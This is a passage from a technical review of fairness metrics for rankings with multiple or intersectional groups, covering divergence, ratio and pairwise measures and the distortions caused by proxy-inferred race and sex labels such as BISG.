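AWRF compares the whole list with the target once. In the Jensen–Shannon form from the TREC Fair Ranking Track, where 1 is fair, the example scores 0.999 on each attribute and 0.982 for the combinations, so AWRF does detect the hidden unfairness, but only in the second decimal place. Even the worst order of these eight people would score 0.976.

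The choice of divergence also matters when a group's target share is zero. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness*, by Tetsuya Sakai and colleagues, notes that this can easily happen when an auditor combines several attributes to define a group, such as men over 90 in some further category. If a member of that group appears in the list, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays between 0 and 1 because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

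### Ratios between groups

Geyik and colleagues also proposed Skew, which gives each group its own score:

Skew(g, k) = share of group g in the top k / target share of g

They take the natural logarithm of this ratio, so 0 is fair and a negative value means under-representation. Ghosh and colleagues leave out the logarithm, so 1 is fair. To get one number for the list, they divide the lowest value of any group by the highest. They use the same rule for exposure:

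skew ratio = lowest Skew / highest Skew

attention ratio = lowest mean attention / highest mean attention

Mean attention is another name for a group's average exposure. Sakai and colleagues describe a version with geometric weights, called Attention Bias Ratio.

In the top four places of the example, MX and WY have a Skew of 2, and MY and WX have a Skew of 0. The skew ratio is therefore 0 for the combinations, although it is 1 both by sex and by ethnic group. The attention ratio with logarithmic weights is 0.85 by sex, 0.86 by ethnic group and 0.48 for the combinations.

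Ghosh and colleagues base the rule on John Rawls's theory of justice, in which the test of an arrangement is how it treats the worst-off. The rule is easy to explain and reveals a badly treated group that an average could hide. Sakai and colleagues object that it leaves out every group between the two extremes. For example, four groups with mean attention of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 have the same ratio as four with 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, though three groups are disadvantaged in the second case. This seems a good reason to publish each group's score with the ratio, and doing so requires no further data.

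### Pairwise comparison across attributes

Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison (2022), in *MANI-Rank*, extend pairwise parity to any number of groups. Their example is an admissions committee that must merge its members' rankings of scholarship applicants into one list without bias by sex, by race or by the two together. For each group they calculate a favoured pair representation, or FPR:

FPR(G) = (number of pairs with a member of G above a non-member) / (|G| × (n − |G|))

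|G| is the size of the group and n is the length of the list. The denominator counts only the pairs that involve the group in question. With this choice, an FPR of 0.5 is fair whatever the size or number of groups, which was not the case when earlier researchers divided by all the mixed pairs in the list. A value of 0 means that the whole group is at the bottom, and 1 means that it is at the top.

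Cachel and colleagues then take the largest difference in FPR between any two groups. They call this difference Attribute Rank Parity when the groups come from one attribute, and Intersectional Rank Parity when the groups are combinations of attributes. A value of 0 is fair and 1 is the worst possible, despite the names. In the example, men, women, X and Y all have an FPR of 0.5, so both attribute gaps are 0. MX and WY have an FPR of 0.833, and MY and WX have 0.167, so the intersectional gap is 0.667.

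The formula can be rewritten in terms of a group's mean rank:

FPR(G) = 1/2 + ((n + 1)/2 − mean rank of G) / (n − |G|)

A group is therefore at parity when its mean rank equals that of the whole list. If every combination is at parity, so is each sex and each ethnic group. But if the combinations are only close to parity, the gap between the sexes or ethnic groups can be wider than the gap between combinations. Suppose four combinations of equal size have an FPR of 0.55 for both groups of men and 0.45 for both groups of women. The intersectional gap is 0.10, but the gap between the sexes is 0.15, because larger groups have fewer outsiders to be compared with. This supports the requirement in *MANI-Rank* that a fair list keep both kinds of gap small.

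The example's scores on all these measures are:

| Measure | Fair value | By sex | By ethnic group | Four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rKL, prefixes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| NDKL | see text | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.672 |
| AWRF, Jensen–Shannon | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| Skew ratio, top four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention ratio | 1 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Largest FPR gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

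All six measures show more unfairness for combinations of the two attributes than for either one alone, but this is weak evidence of bias in the process that produced the list, because randomly ordering the same eight people gives an intersectional gap of 0.667 or more in 52% of cases.

### Very small groups and absent groups

Dividing people by several attributes soon produces groups with one member or none, and the metrics differ most in these cases. The next table assumes that one group is missing from the list and that all the others appear in the right proportions throughout.

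| Measure | Missing group has a 10% target | Missing group has a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| NDKL (about 0 is fair) | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| AWRF, Jensen–Shannon (1 is fair) | 0.948 | 0.995 |
| Skew ratio (1 is fair) | 0 | 0 |
| Attention ratio | undefined | undefined |
| FPR of the missing group | undefined | undefined |

The divergences weight each group by its size, so excluding a 1% group entirely hardly changes them. The original rKL cannot detect the exclusion at all, because it takes its target proportions from the list itself. The NDKL figures leave out the small deviations that no list can avoid in its first few places.

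The skew ratio has the opposite weakness. It is 0 if any group is missing from the top k, even when chance could explain the absence. A group with a 1% target is absent from about 90% of random top tens drawn from a large pool, so an auditor who uses the ratio with small groups will find the worst possible score in most fair lists. If one member of that group gets in, the group's Skew is 10.

If a group has no members in the list, dividing its attention by its number of members there gives 0/0, so its attention ratio is undefined. If the auditor then leaves the group out, its complete exclusion from the list has no effect on the score. Dividing by the group's number of members in the candidate pool would give a ratio of 0 instead.

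Pairwise scores also leave out missing groups, because those groups form no pairs. If a group has one member, its FPR depends entirely on that person's rank. For ten one-person groups in a random list of 100, the average gap between the highest and lowest FPR is 0.83. A large maximum gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor compares it with the gaps in random orders of the same people.

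No single metric seems able to reveal unfairness to a very small group without also being sensitive to chance. One person's rank can noticeably change a score that ignores group size, but weighting by size can hide how members of small groups are treated. Ghosh and colleagues warn that practitioners often respond by dropping small minorities from the data or merging them with other groups, which again hides unfairness to people with particular combinations of attributes.

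### Ordered groups and several attributes

All the measures so far treat groups as unordered categories. This is reasonable for ethnicity, but income bands have an order. Sakai and colleagues use the example of a scholarship list that should give 75% of its places to the poorest of four income groups and 25% to the second poorest. Suppose two lists both give 75% to the poorest group, but one gives the remaining 25% to the third poorest and the other gives it to the richest. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target is 0.25 for both lists, although the second is further from the aim.

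The framework of Sakai and colleagues can account for this difference. Its score for one attribute is:

GF = Σ attention(k) × (1 − divergence between Pₖ and the target), summed over places k

Pₖ is the average of the group probabilities of the top k items, so the framework accepts soft membership. An item with no known group counts as belonging equally to every group. If relevance judgements exist, the reader's attention falls faster after a relevant item, since a satisfied reader may stop there. Otherwise, attention falls by 15% with each place down the ranking.

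For unordered groups, the framework uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For C ordered groups, it offers two alternatives:

NMD = Σ |F(i) − F*(i)| / (C − 1), summed over groups i

RNOD = √( average over i of Σⱼ |i − j| × (pⱼ − p*ⱼ)² / (C − 1) )

Here p and p\* are the actual and target shares, and F and F\* are the same shares added up from the first group to group i. NMD, the normalised match distance, measures how far shares would have to move along the scale to match the target. RNOD, the root normalised order-aware divergence, squares each group's error and multiplies it by that group's distance from each group with a non-zero target. In the scholarship example, NMD is 0.083 if the spare places go to the third group and 0.167 if they go to the richest. RNOD is 0.204 in the first case and 0.250 in the second. With two groups, NMD and RNOD are identical.

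Sakai and colleagues tested the distances on 418 queries from a Japanese service that searches for shops and restaurants. They scored the top ten results on two attributes, ownership and number of user reviews. For ownership, the target was equal exposure for every company, however many branches it has. For reviews, the target was the overall distribution of four ordered groups in the query log: 45% with no reviews, 22% with 1 to 10, 23% with 11 to 100 and 10% with more.

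| Ranking | Ownership, Jensen–Shannon | Reviews, Jensen–Shannon | Reviews, NMD | Reviews, RNOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.404 | 0.495 | 0.542 | 0.460 |
| Original, one branch per company | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| Sorted by rating | 0.401 | 0.445 | 0.551 | 0.422 |
| Sorted by rating, one branch per company | 0.479 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.470 |

Higher scores mean fairer rankings, but the maximum here is 0.80 because the attention weights of ten places do not add up to 1. Limiting each company to one branch improved every score. Sorting by rating pushes shops without reviews down the list, and the scores fell as expected with two of the distances. With NMD, the score rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

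One query shows why the measures disagree. The published scores imply that the original top ten had eight shops with no reviews and two with 1 to 10, while the list sorted by rating had three with none and seven with 1 to 10. Sakai and colleagues consider the original closer to the target, which has most shops in the lowest group, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence and RNOD also rate it as closer. NMD gives the sorted list a better score because both lists lack shops from the two upper groups, and shops with 1 to 10 reviews are nearer to those groups than shops with none. This result follows from measuring distance along a scale, so it is not clearly a fault.

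In the 102 queries where one distance disagreed with the other two, the one that disagreed was NMD in 83, the Jensen–Shannon divergence in 16 and RNOD in 3. The paper recommends calculating more than one distance and examining the cases where they differ. That is sensible for research, but an auditor should choose the distance before seeing the results.

The framework scores each attribute separately and averages the scores, because combined categories have no natural order. If the target is a woman under 20, it is unclear whether a man of 30 or a woman of 50 is the closer match. Separate scores also avoid many of the empty groups that combining attributes creates. Relevance can be included as another component.

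Sakai and colleagues call the average a measure of intersectional fairness, but it cannot detect the problem in the eight-candidate list. Every prefix of that list is as balanced as possible by sex and by ethnic group, so the list gets the highest score any ordering of these candidates could get, both on each attribute and on the average. An auditor worried about combinations would have to treat the combined categories as a single attribute, which the framework allows.

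Divergences also don't show which group benefits, but the framework fixes this. For two groups, Sakai and colleagues calculate the score twice, with a target of 100% for each group in turn, and subtract one score from the other. They applied this to 21 systems that searched for arguments on 49 controversial topics. Eighteen favoured arguments for the proposition, and three slightly favoured arguments against it.

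The paper described plans for a shared evaluation task based on the framework. The task became FairWeb at NTCIR, a Japanese series of evaluation campaigns for search systems.

### How far the metrics agree

Raj and Ekstrand compared fair-ranking metrics on book recommendations from four algorithms and on three sets of academic search results, from 14, 23 and 5 systems. The metrics showed no clear consensus, and those that ordered the systems similarly on one data set often disagreed on another. The pair that agreed most consistently was expected exposure loss and AWRF with a target of equal exposure. Expected exposure loss compares the exposure groups get with what they would get if a system ordered items only by relevance and varied the order of ties.

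This comparison gives limited guidance on many groups. Raj and Ekstrand calculated AWRF as the difference in one protected group's share, not as a divergence over several groups. They also excluded the prefix metrics, including rKL, from the tests because missing labels and special cases made them too hard to apply. For example, a list with fewer than ten labelled items counts as perfectly fair, and Z is difficult to compute when some memberships are unknown. Correlations between rankings of only four or five systems are also not very informative.

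Agreement with other measures of search quality also depends on the data. The fairness score of Sakai and colleagues had a correlation of 0.65 with an existing diversity measure in the argument-search experiment, where each item had one of two labels. The correlation was 0.90 on web searches with 3 to 24 groups and soft membership. One possible reason for the higher figure is that the fairness target and the diversity measure used the same probabilities.

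The formal analysis by Schumacher and colleagues helps explain why metrics disagree. rKL and AWRF each have only one of the properties they tested, a fixed range of values. Several failures appear when an auditor sees only the part of a population that a search retrieved. Schumacher and colleagues also compare a list whose only protected person is in first place with a list of the same length in which the protected people make up exactly the lower half. They argue that the first list should score better if the lists are short and the second if they are long. The exposure difference and exposure ratio satisfy both conditions, while rKL and AWRF satisfy neither.

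When the protected group is 10% of the population, AWRF is higher for the list with one protected person whenever the lists have six or more places. This is a fault only if more places for the protected group are always better. A group with half the places has five times its target share, and AWRF scores any departure from the target as unfair. The disagreement is partly about what fairness means, so more testing would not resolve it.

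Schumacher and colleagues used two groups in all their tests. They expect most of their findings to hold for more groups. This seems likely for the failures they found, since a metric that works poorly with two groups will not improve when more are added.

### Link prediction and other recent uses

The most detailed recent test with many groups concerns link prediction, which social networks use to suggest new contacts. The ranked items are pairs of people, so an attribute with two values gives three types of pair, such as woman–woman, woman–man and man–man. The usual fairness check compares links within groups to links between groups, so it counts woman–woman and man–man pairs together. João Mattos and colleagues argued in 2025 that this hides unfairness between those two types, and proposed measuring NDKL over all pair types instead. They also built MORAL, which re-ranks links to match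 the target.

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the study on six networks and confirmed the main claims. The usual check hardly changed when exposure shifted between the two kinds of within-group link, while NDKL changed substantially. They also found that the original code computed its target from the share of people in each group rather than the share of each pair type. Such an error can go unnoticed because the metric still produces a plausible number.

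MORAL chooses each link to minimise the divergence that NDKL measures, so a good NDKL score was almost guaranteed. Oldenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of AWRF as a separate check. This version uses logarithmic attention weights and definite group labels, and it sums the absolute differences between exposure and target, so 0 is fair. MORAL scored between 0.001 and 0.003 on every network. This is fairly good evidence that it reduces unequal exposure in general, not just as measured by NDKL, although both metrics use the same target and attention weights.

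For the other methods, NDKL and AWRF do not always agree. On one sample of the Slovak network Pokec, NDKL was 0.02 for DetConstSort, a re-ranking method, and 0.03 for FairWalk, which changes how the software represents people. AWRF had the opposite order, at 0.123 for DetConstSort and 0.062 for FairWalk. The NDKL difference is within the variation between runs, but an auditor who reported only NDKL would have missed the twofold difference in AWRF.

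The study also divided the people in a credit data set into up to ten age bands, which gives 55 types of pair. Both metrics worsened as the number of types grew, and NDKL rose faster. Oldenburg and colleagues attribute this partly to the way NDKL adds up deviations at every prefix. By a rough calculation, if all types were equally common, the fairest possible order of 1,000 links would have an NDKL of about 0.01 with three types and about 0.16 with 55, while the minimum AWRF would stay close to 0. The study's advice to report both metrics when there are many groups is sound, but NDKL would be easier to interpret if its minimum were reported too.

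This study's target is the existing mix of links in the network. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that a low score means only that the software has not changed that mix, which may reflect past discrimination.

*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) considers decisions where the importance of each criterion is uncertain, such as promotions based on productivity, skills and attendance. The method simulates many rankings with different criterion weights, then uses rKL or NDKL to give the fairer rankings more influence on the result. Both metrics can be used with more than two groups, but the study uses only two, one privileged and one unprivileged.

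## Using inferred labels as if they were true, 2019 to 2022

Soft membership keeps the uncertainty about a person's group in the calculation. A more common approach is to infer each person's most likely group, called a proxy label, and treat it as if the person had stated it. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers worked out how proxy labels distort the measured gap between groups, and what happens when a company uses them to make a ranking fairer.

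### From a surname and an address to a probability

In the United States, the usual way to infer race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). US law generally bars car lenders from asking applicants about race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, used BISG to check the lenders for discrimination. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the procedure. Suppose a borrower named Dana Smith lives in a census block group of 1,000 adults: 600 Black, 300 White, 80 Hispanic, 10 Asian or Pacific Islander, 8 multiracial and 2 American Indian.

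1. A program cleans up the surname and looks for it in the Census Bureau's list of 151,671 surnames, which covers about 90% of the population. The CFPB drops people whose names are not on the list.
2. The list gives the share of each group among people with that surname.
3. The program matches the address to a census block group.
4. For each group, it calculates the fraction of the group's adults nationwide who live in that block group.
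5. It multiplies the figures from steps 2 and 4 for each group, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Adults living in the block group, per million of the group | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 1.91 | 1.398 | 22.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 21.85 | 4.854 | 76.4% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 2.40 | 0.037 | 0.6% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 0.84 | 0.003 | 0.1% |
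| American Indian | 0.85% | 1.24 | 0.011 | 0.2% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 2.86 | 0.047 | 0.7% |

The surname alone suggests that Dana is White, but adding the address reverses this. The calculation assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. If Dana is Black and moves to a block group with 900 White and 50 Black adults, the estimated probability that Dana is Black falls to about 9%. BISG therefore tends to be wrong about people who live mostly among members of other groups.

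An analyst has to choose a threshold to turn the probabilities into labels. Dana counts as Black with a threshold of 50%, but not with the 80% that some practitioners use. The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications with self-reported race, and its published counts give these group error rates, where q is the share of a group's members who don't get its label and p is the share of non-members who do.

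| Group | q at 80% | p at 80% | q at 50% | p at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 12.0% | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Black | 61.0% | 0.3% | 40.2% | 1.5% |
| Hispanic | 34.7% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 1.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 27.2% | 0.6% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

Even these low values of p can distort the measured exposure of a small group. In a list of 1,000 people with 10 Hispanic members, the 80% rule would find six or seven of them and mislabel about six other people as Hispanic. Nearly half of the group's measured exposure would then belong to people outside it. In its own analyses, the CFPB uses the probabilities directly instead of applying a threshold.

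### Error rates of current methods

In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) asked six language models to infer race from a name and county. The test used 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with 2,500 from each of four groups in each state. The table shows the share classified correctly by BISG and by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the six.

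| Group | BISG, Florida | Gemini, Florida | BISG, North Carolina | Gemini, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 88.4% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 81.7% | 53.1% | 80.0% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 92.3% | 77.0% | 84.9% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 84.5% |

The comparison favours the language model, which was given first names as well as surnames. Gemini's overall accuracy in Florida fell from 83.8% to 76.0% when it was given only the surname and county, compared with 68.2% for BISG. BISG also had only county data, which is much coarser than the block groups the CFPB uses. Not every language model did better than BISG. The smallest of the six, GLM-4.7-Flash, correctly identified only 43.1% of Black voters in Florida.

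BISG's errors also vary with income. In North Carolina, it misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. Gemini's errors had no statistically significant trend with income, though the result was close to the usual cut-off (p = 0.06). Such a trend matters when ranking borrowers or job candidates, because income probably affects their order too.

Error rates by race can hide differences between women and men. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used voter files covering more than 38 million people in six states to test a version of BISG that includes first names. The method correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women, compared with 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women, compared with 85.8% of Hispanic men. Much of the difference arises because some women take the surname of a husband of another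 race. In North Carolina, the method correctly classified only 10.9% of Hispanic women who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race. When Dasanaike used their earlier surnames, the figure rose to 50.6%. An intersectional audit that infers race from surnames will therefore be least reliable for some of the groups it is meant to examine.

Probabilities give better group totals than labels do. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, assigned each Florida voter their most likely race according to BISG, which overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Adding up the probabilities instead understated the White share by only 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. But better totals are not enough for a fairness metric, which also depends on where in the list the errors fall.

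### The bias from thresholds and the bias from weights

According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), earlier studies of mortgage data had found that audits using BISG tended to overstate racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), presented in January 2019, explained why. It analysed two ways to estimate the gap in an average outcome, such as loan approval, between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

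The threshold estimator labels people whose probability for a group exceeds a cut-off, leaves out everyone else, and compares the averages of the labelled people. The weighted estimator keeps everyone and uses the probabilities as weights:

weighted mean for group g = Σ πᵢ(g) × yᵢ / Σ πᵢ(g)

Here πᵢ(g) is the probability that person i belongs to group g, and yᵢ is the person's outcome.

In their example, a rich neighbourhood and a poor one have 100 residents each, and the advantaged group makes up 70% of the first and 30% of the second. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who infers group from neighbourhood with a cut-off of 50% labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged,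 and so measures a gap of 100 points. The weighted estimator gives the correct gap of 40 points.

Weighting does not always work this well. In another example, the lender approves 70% of advantaged and 80% of disadvantaged applicants in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points, but the threshold estimate is 46 and the weighted estimate is 18. The weighted estimate is wrong because it assigns both groups the neighbourhood's average approval rate, when their rates differ within each neighbourhood.

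Chen and colleagues prove that this is the weighted estimator's only source of bias in a large sample with accurate probabilities:

bias of weighted mean = − average of Cov(membership, outcome | proxy inputs) / group's share of the population

The covariance measures whether members do better or worse than non-members with the same proxy inputs, such as name or address. If it is zero, the estimate is correct. If members of the disadvantaged group do worse than non-members with the same inputs, the estimate understates the gap.

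The threshold estimator has two sources of bias. The formula in the paper has three coefficients, but it simplifies to:

bias of threshold mean = f × Δ₁ − q × Δ₂

Here f is the share of people with the label who are not members, and q is the share of members without the label, including anyone the cut-off leaves out. Δ₁ is the average outcome of wrongly labelled people minus that of correctly labelled people. Δ₂ is the average outcome of members without the label minus that of correctly labelled people. In the first example, the missed members of the disadvantaged group are those who live in the rich neighbourhood and get loans. Leaving them out lowers the group's measured approval rate from 30% to 0%.

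Both errors appeared in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 when race was inferred only from the census tract. The threshold estimator overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the error tended to grow with the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of unlabelled people from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted estimator understated the gaps because most people lived in tracts where White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian applicants, the threshold estimate could be too high or too low.

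Thresholds do not always inflate a gap. Chasalow and colleagues prove that, within a single area, labels based on the most likely group shrink it:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − f₁ − f₀)

f₁ is the share of labelled members who are not members, and f₀ is the share of labelled non-members who are. The proof assumes that the outcome does not depend on the name once group and area are known. The two results are compatible because the overstatement in the mortgage data came from differences between areas. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) also found that BISG pulled the racial gaps it studied towards zero. Without true labels, an auditor cannot assume that a proxy errs on the safe side.

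### Position weight as the outcome

These results also apply to rankings if each person's outcome is their position weight. The gap in average outcomes is then the exposure difference. An auditor can analyse a prefix metric the same way, with an outcome of 1 for people in the top k and 0 for everyone else.

In the running example of six job candidates, the true exposure difference between women and men is −0.273. Weighting by the inferred probabilities gives −0.174, which is 64% of the true figure. To find where the rest went, subtract each candidate's probability of being a woman from the true label (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) and multiply by the position weight:

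| Rank | True label minus probability | Multiplied by position weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.100 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.252 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.100 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.086 |
| 5 | +0.4 | +0.155 |
| 6 | +0.1 | +0.036 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.148 |

The errors in the probabilities cancel out, but the errors in exposure add up to 0.148. The estimate wrongly adds 0.252 to women's exposure from the man at rank 2 and leaves out 0.155 from the woman at rank 5. These two candidates account for two-thirds of the total. Divided by three, the total makes the estimate of women's average exposure 0.049 too high and the estimate of men's too low by the same amount. This is the covariance in the theorem, calculated for a single list in which the women rank lower than their inferred probabilities predict.

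Whether this happens depends on why women rank lower. If an employer discriminates by first name, and the proxy uses the same first names, position depends only on the proxy's inputs. The covariance is then zero and the weighted estimate is correct. If women rank lower because of career breaks, which cannot be inferred from their names, the estimate understates the gap.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a large population in which the six probabilities are equally common and accurate:

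| What position weight depends on | Weighted estimate | Labels cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True sex only | 35% of the true gap | 53% |
| Inferred probability only (in proportion) | 100% | 154% |

Neither method is better in both cases. When position depends on true sex, labels recover more of the gap than probabilities do, although they discard information. The weighted estimate's error is easier to interpret, however. If an auditor has good reason to think that women also do worse than men with similar names, the weighted estimate is a lower limit for the gap.

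Married surnames are a source of such covariance for race. Dasanaike's 2026 study of surnames derives the resulting error in a weighted estimate for women of one race:

bias = δ × m(1 − m)(a₀ − a₁) / (m × a₁ + (1 − m) × a₀)

Here m is the share of these women who have the surname of a husband of another race, a₁ is the average probability that the proxy assigns to their true race, and a₀ is the same average for the women without such surnames. δ is the average outcome of the women without such surnames minus that of the women with them. The formula ignores women of other races whom the proxy wrongly includes. About 13% of Asian women in the voter files had the surname of a partner of another race. If a₁ were 0.2 and a₀ were 0.65, the estimate of Asian women's average exposure would be wrong by about 9% of δ. This error is small unless the two sets of women rank very differently.

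The BIRDiE method tries to remove this kind of covariance by assuming that, within a race and area, outcomes do not depend on surnames. McCartan, Fisher and their co-authors report that it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84% in a test on North Carolina voters. But married surnames violate its assumption too, and Dasanaike found that the method nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in partisanship among Asian voters.

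### Re-ranking with inferred labels

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested what happens when a company re-ranks candidates using proxy labels. The experiments used DetConstSort, a re-ranking method from LinkedIn. It tries to give each group at least its target share of every prefix of the ranking, rounded down to a whole number of candidates, while keeping high-scoring candidates as high as possible.

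The study covered five inference systems. EthCNN, Ethnicolr and NamePrism infer race from names, Genderize infers gender from first names, and DeepFace infers both from photographs. Ghosh and colleagues measured the error rates of the four name-based systems on North Carolina voter records and those of DeepFace on FairFace, a set of labelled face images. The systems tended to misclassify minorities as White, and DeepFace tended to misclassify women as men.

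For the simulations, they generated 1,000 people per group with random scores, re-ranked them into lists of 300 and varied label accuracy from 10% to 100%. They repeated each simulation 100 times. The table gives the average scores before re-ranking. A fair list has an NDKL close to 0 and an Attention Bias Ratio (ABR) of 1.

| Target distribution | NDKL | ABR |
|---|---|---|
| A: one-third each White, Black and Asian | 0.08 | 0.66 |
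| B: 20% White, 30% Black, 50% Asian | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| C: 10% White, 30% Black, 60% Asian | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| D: 10% White, 20% Black, 70% Asian | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| E: 25% each White, Black, Asian and Hispanic | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| F: 10% White, 20% Black, 60% Asian, 10% Hispanic | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Both metrics improved as the labels became more accurate. With inaccurate labels, the re-ranked list sometimes scored worse than the original. The usual measure of ranking quality hardly changed, so a company that monitored only quality would not notice the problem.

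The three case studies covered 3,251 chess players, 3,308 start-up founders and 1,115 equestrians. Gender came from the source websites, and crowd workers judged race from photographs. Ghosh and colleagues show the scores only in charts, but they describe the main results in words.

In chess, White and Asian men were over-represented near the top of the original list. Re-ranking with inferred labels gave much worse fairness scores than re-ranking with the reference labels, and the combination of EthCNN and Genderize scored worse than no re-ranking at all. It labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men as White. Actual Hispanic men were less represented than in the original list. Some high-scoring men were also labelled as women and took places the method had reserved for women, so women got less attention than before.

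The original list of founders was already close to fair. All five people the systems labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian, so re-ranking did not help actual Hispanic men. NamePrism mislabelled three high-scoring Black men, and DetConstSort compensated by moving two low-scoring Black men close to the top.

Among equestrians, the overall scores after re-ranking were fairly close to those with the reference labels, but some groups were still disadvantaged. Most systems confused Asian men with White men, so Asian men remained under-represented, while some White women gained high positions because they were mislabelled as Asian men. Ghosh and colleagues give Hispanic men in this data set as an example of a group that the "fair" re-ranking put at a disadvantage it did not have before.

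They advise developers not to give inferred labels to fair-ranking algorithms unless the labels are extremely accurate. They suggest collecting the data directly instead, with care over the categories offered and the risk of misuse. The evidence supports this advice for small groups, where a few errors decided the outcome. It is less conclusive for large groups, because the study tested only one re-ranking method and the equestrian scores improved overall. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a newer model for inferring race from names and addresses, similarly warns against using its output for decisions about individuals, which include re-ranking because it moves particular people up or down.

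The advice does not automatically extend to audits, where a wrong label distorts a measurement but doesn't change anyone's position in the ranking, and where errors can partly cancel out. However, Ghosh and colleagues could see the damage only because they calculated the metrics with reference labels. DetConstSort fills its quotas according to the inferred labels, so an auditor who used the same labels would find the re-ranked list close to fair whatever its real composition.

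### Building known noise into the ranking method

Ghosh and colleagues considered ranking methods that take uncertainty into account, but expected them to be fair only on average over many lists. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, developed a method with a guarantee for a single list. It assumes that each person's probability of belonging to each group is known and that people's memberships are independent. It looks for the most useful ranking in which the expected number of members of each group in the top k stays below a limit, with some slack.

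The slack is unavoidable. Suppose two groups should each have at most half of every prefix, and everyone has a 0.5 probability of belonging to each. Half the time, the top two people belong to the same group, which then has double its limit, and no ranking can prevent this. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method can therefore exceed the limit in the first k places by a fraction that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, and they prove that no method can do much better.

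Their lower bound means that, for some sets of probabilities, no ranking can keep both groups below 7 of the top 10 places, or below 56 of the top 100, with 95% certainty. The guarantee for their method is far weaker in practice because it includes a large constant. By the general formula, with two groups and 95% certainty, the guaranteed maximum falls below double the limit only from about the 70,000th place. In the experiments, they replaced the constant with a much smaller one chosen by rule of thumb, so the evidence that the method works on ordinary lists is empirical.

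Tests of the new method used lists of 25 chosen from 500 items and a score that compares group counts at every fifth place, where 1 is fair. In the artificial data, 40% of the people labelled as minority members and 10% of those labelled as majority members were mislabelled. The new method scored about 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the maximum usefulness. Three existing methods that took the labels as true scored at most 0.68 under strict limits, below the 0.75 for a list with no fairness rule. On image-search results, the new method scored 0.81 and the same three methods at most 0.77. On the chess data from Ghosh and colleagues, with four groups by gender and race, the new method scored 0.67 and the other three at most 0.61, and every method did better than a list with no fairness rule. Using the probabilities therefore seems better than discarding them, though the advantage on real data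 was modest.

The limit on ranking methods also applies to measurement. If everyone has a 0.5 probability of being a woman, the number of women could plausibly be from 2 to 8 in the top 10 and from 40 to 60 in the top 100. An auditor with the same probabilities cannot certify that a list meets a standard tighter than these ranges, even if it does. Mehrotra and Vishnoi also extend their guarantee to limits on position-weighted counts, so the same reasoning applies to exposure.

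Inaccurate probabilities are a bigger problem for an auditor than for a ranking method. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method beat the alternatives on the chess data even though its probabilities, inferred by name-based tools, were badly wrong. Only 31% of the players given a probability above 0.75 of being non-White men actually were. A ranking method can still be useful if the probabilities put people in roughly the right order, but an auditor who added them up would count more than twice as many non-White men in that group as there were.

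## Labelling a sample of the ranked items, 2021

An auditor who distrusts inferred labels can find out the true group of a few people and estimate the fairness metric from that sample. Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues developed this approach for rankings in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021). It doesn't require a model of how names or addresses relate to group membership, but the auditor has to control who gets a label.

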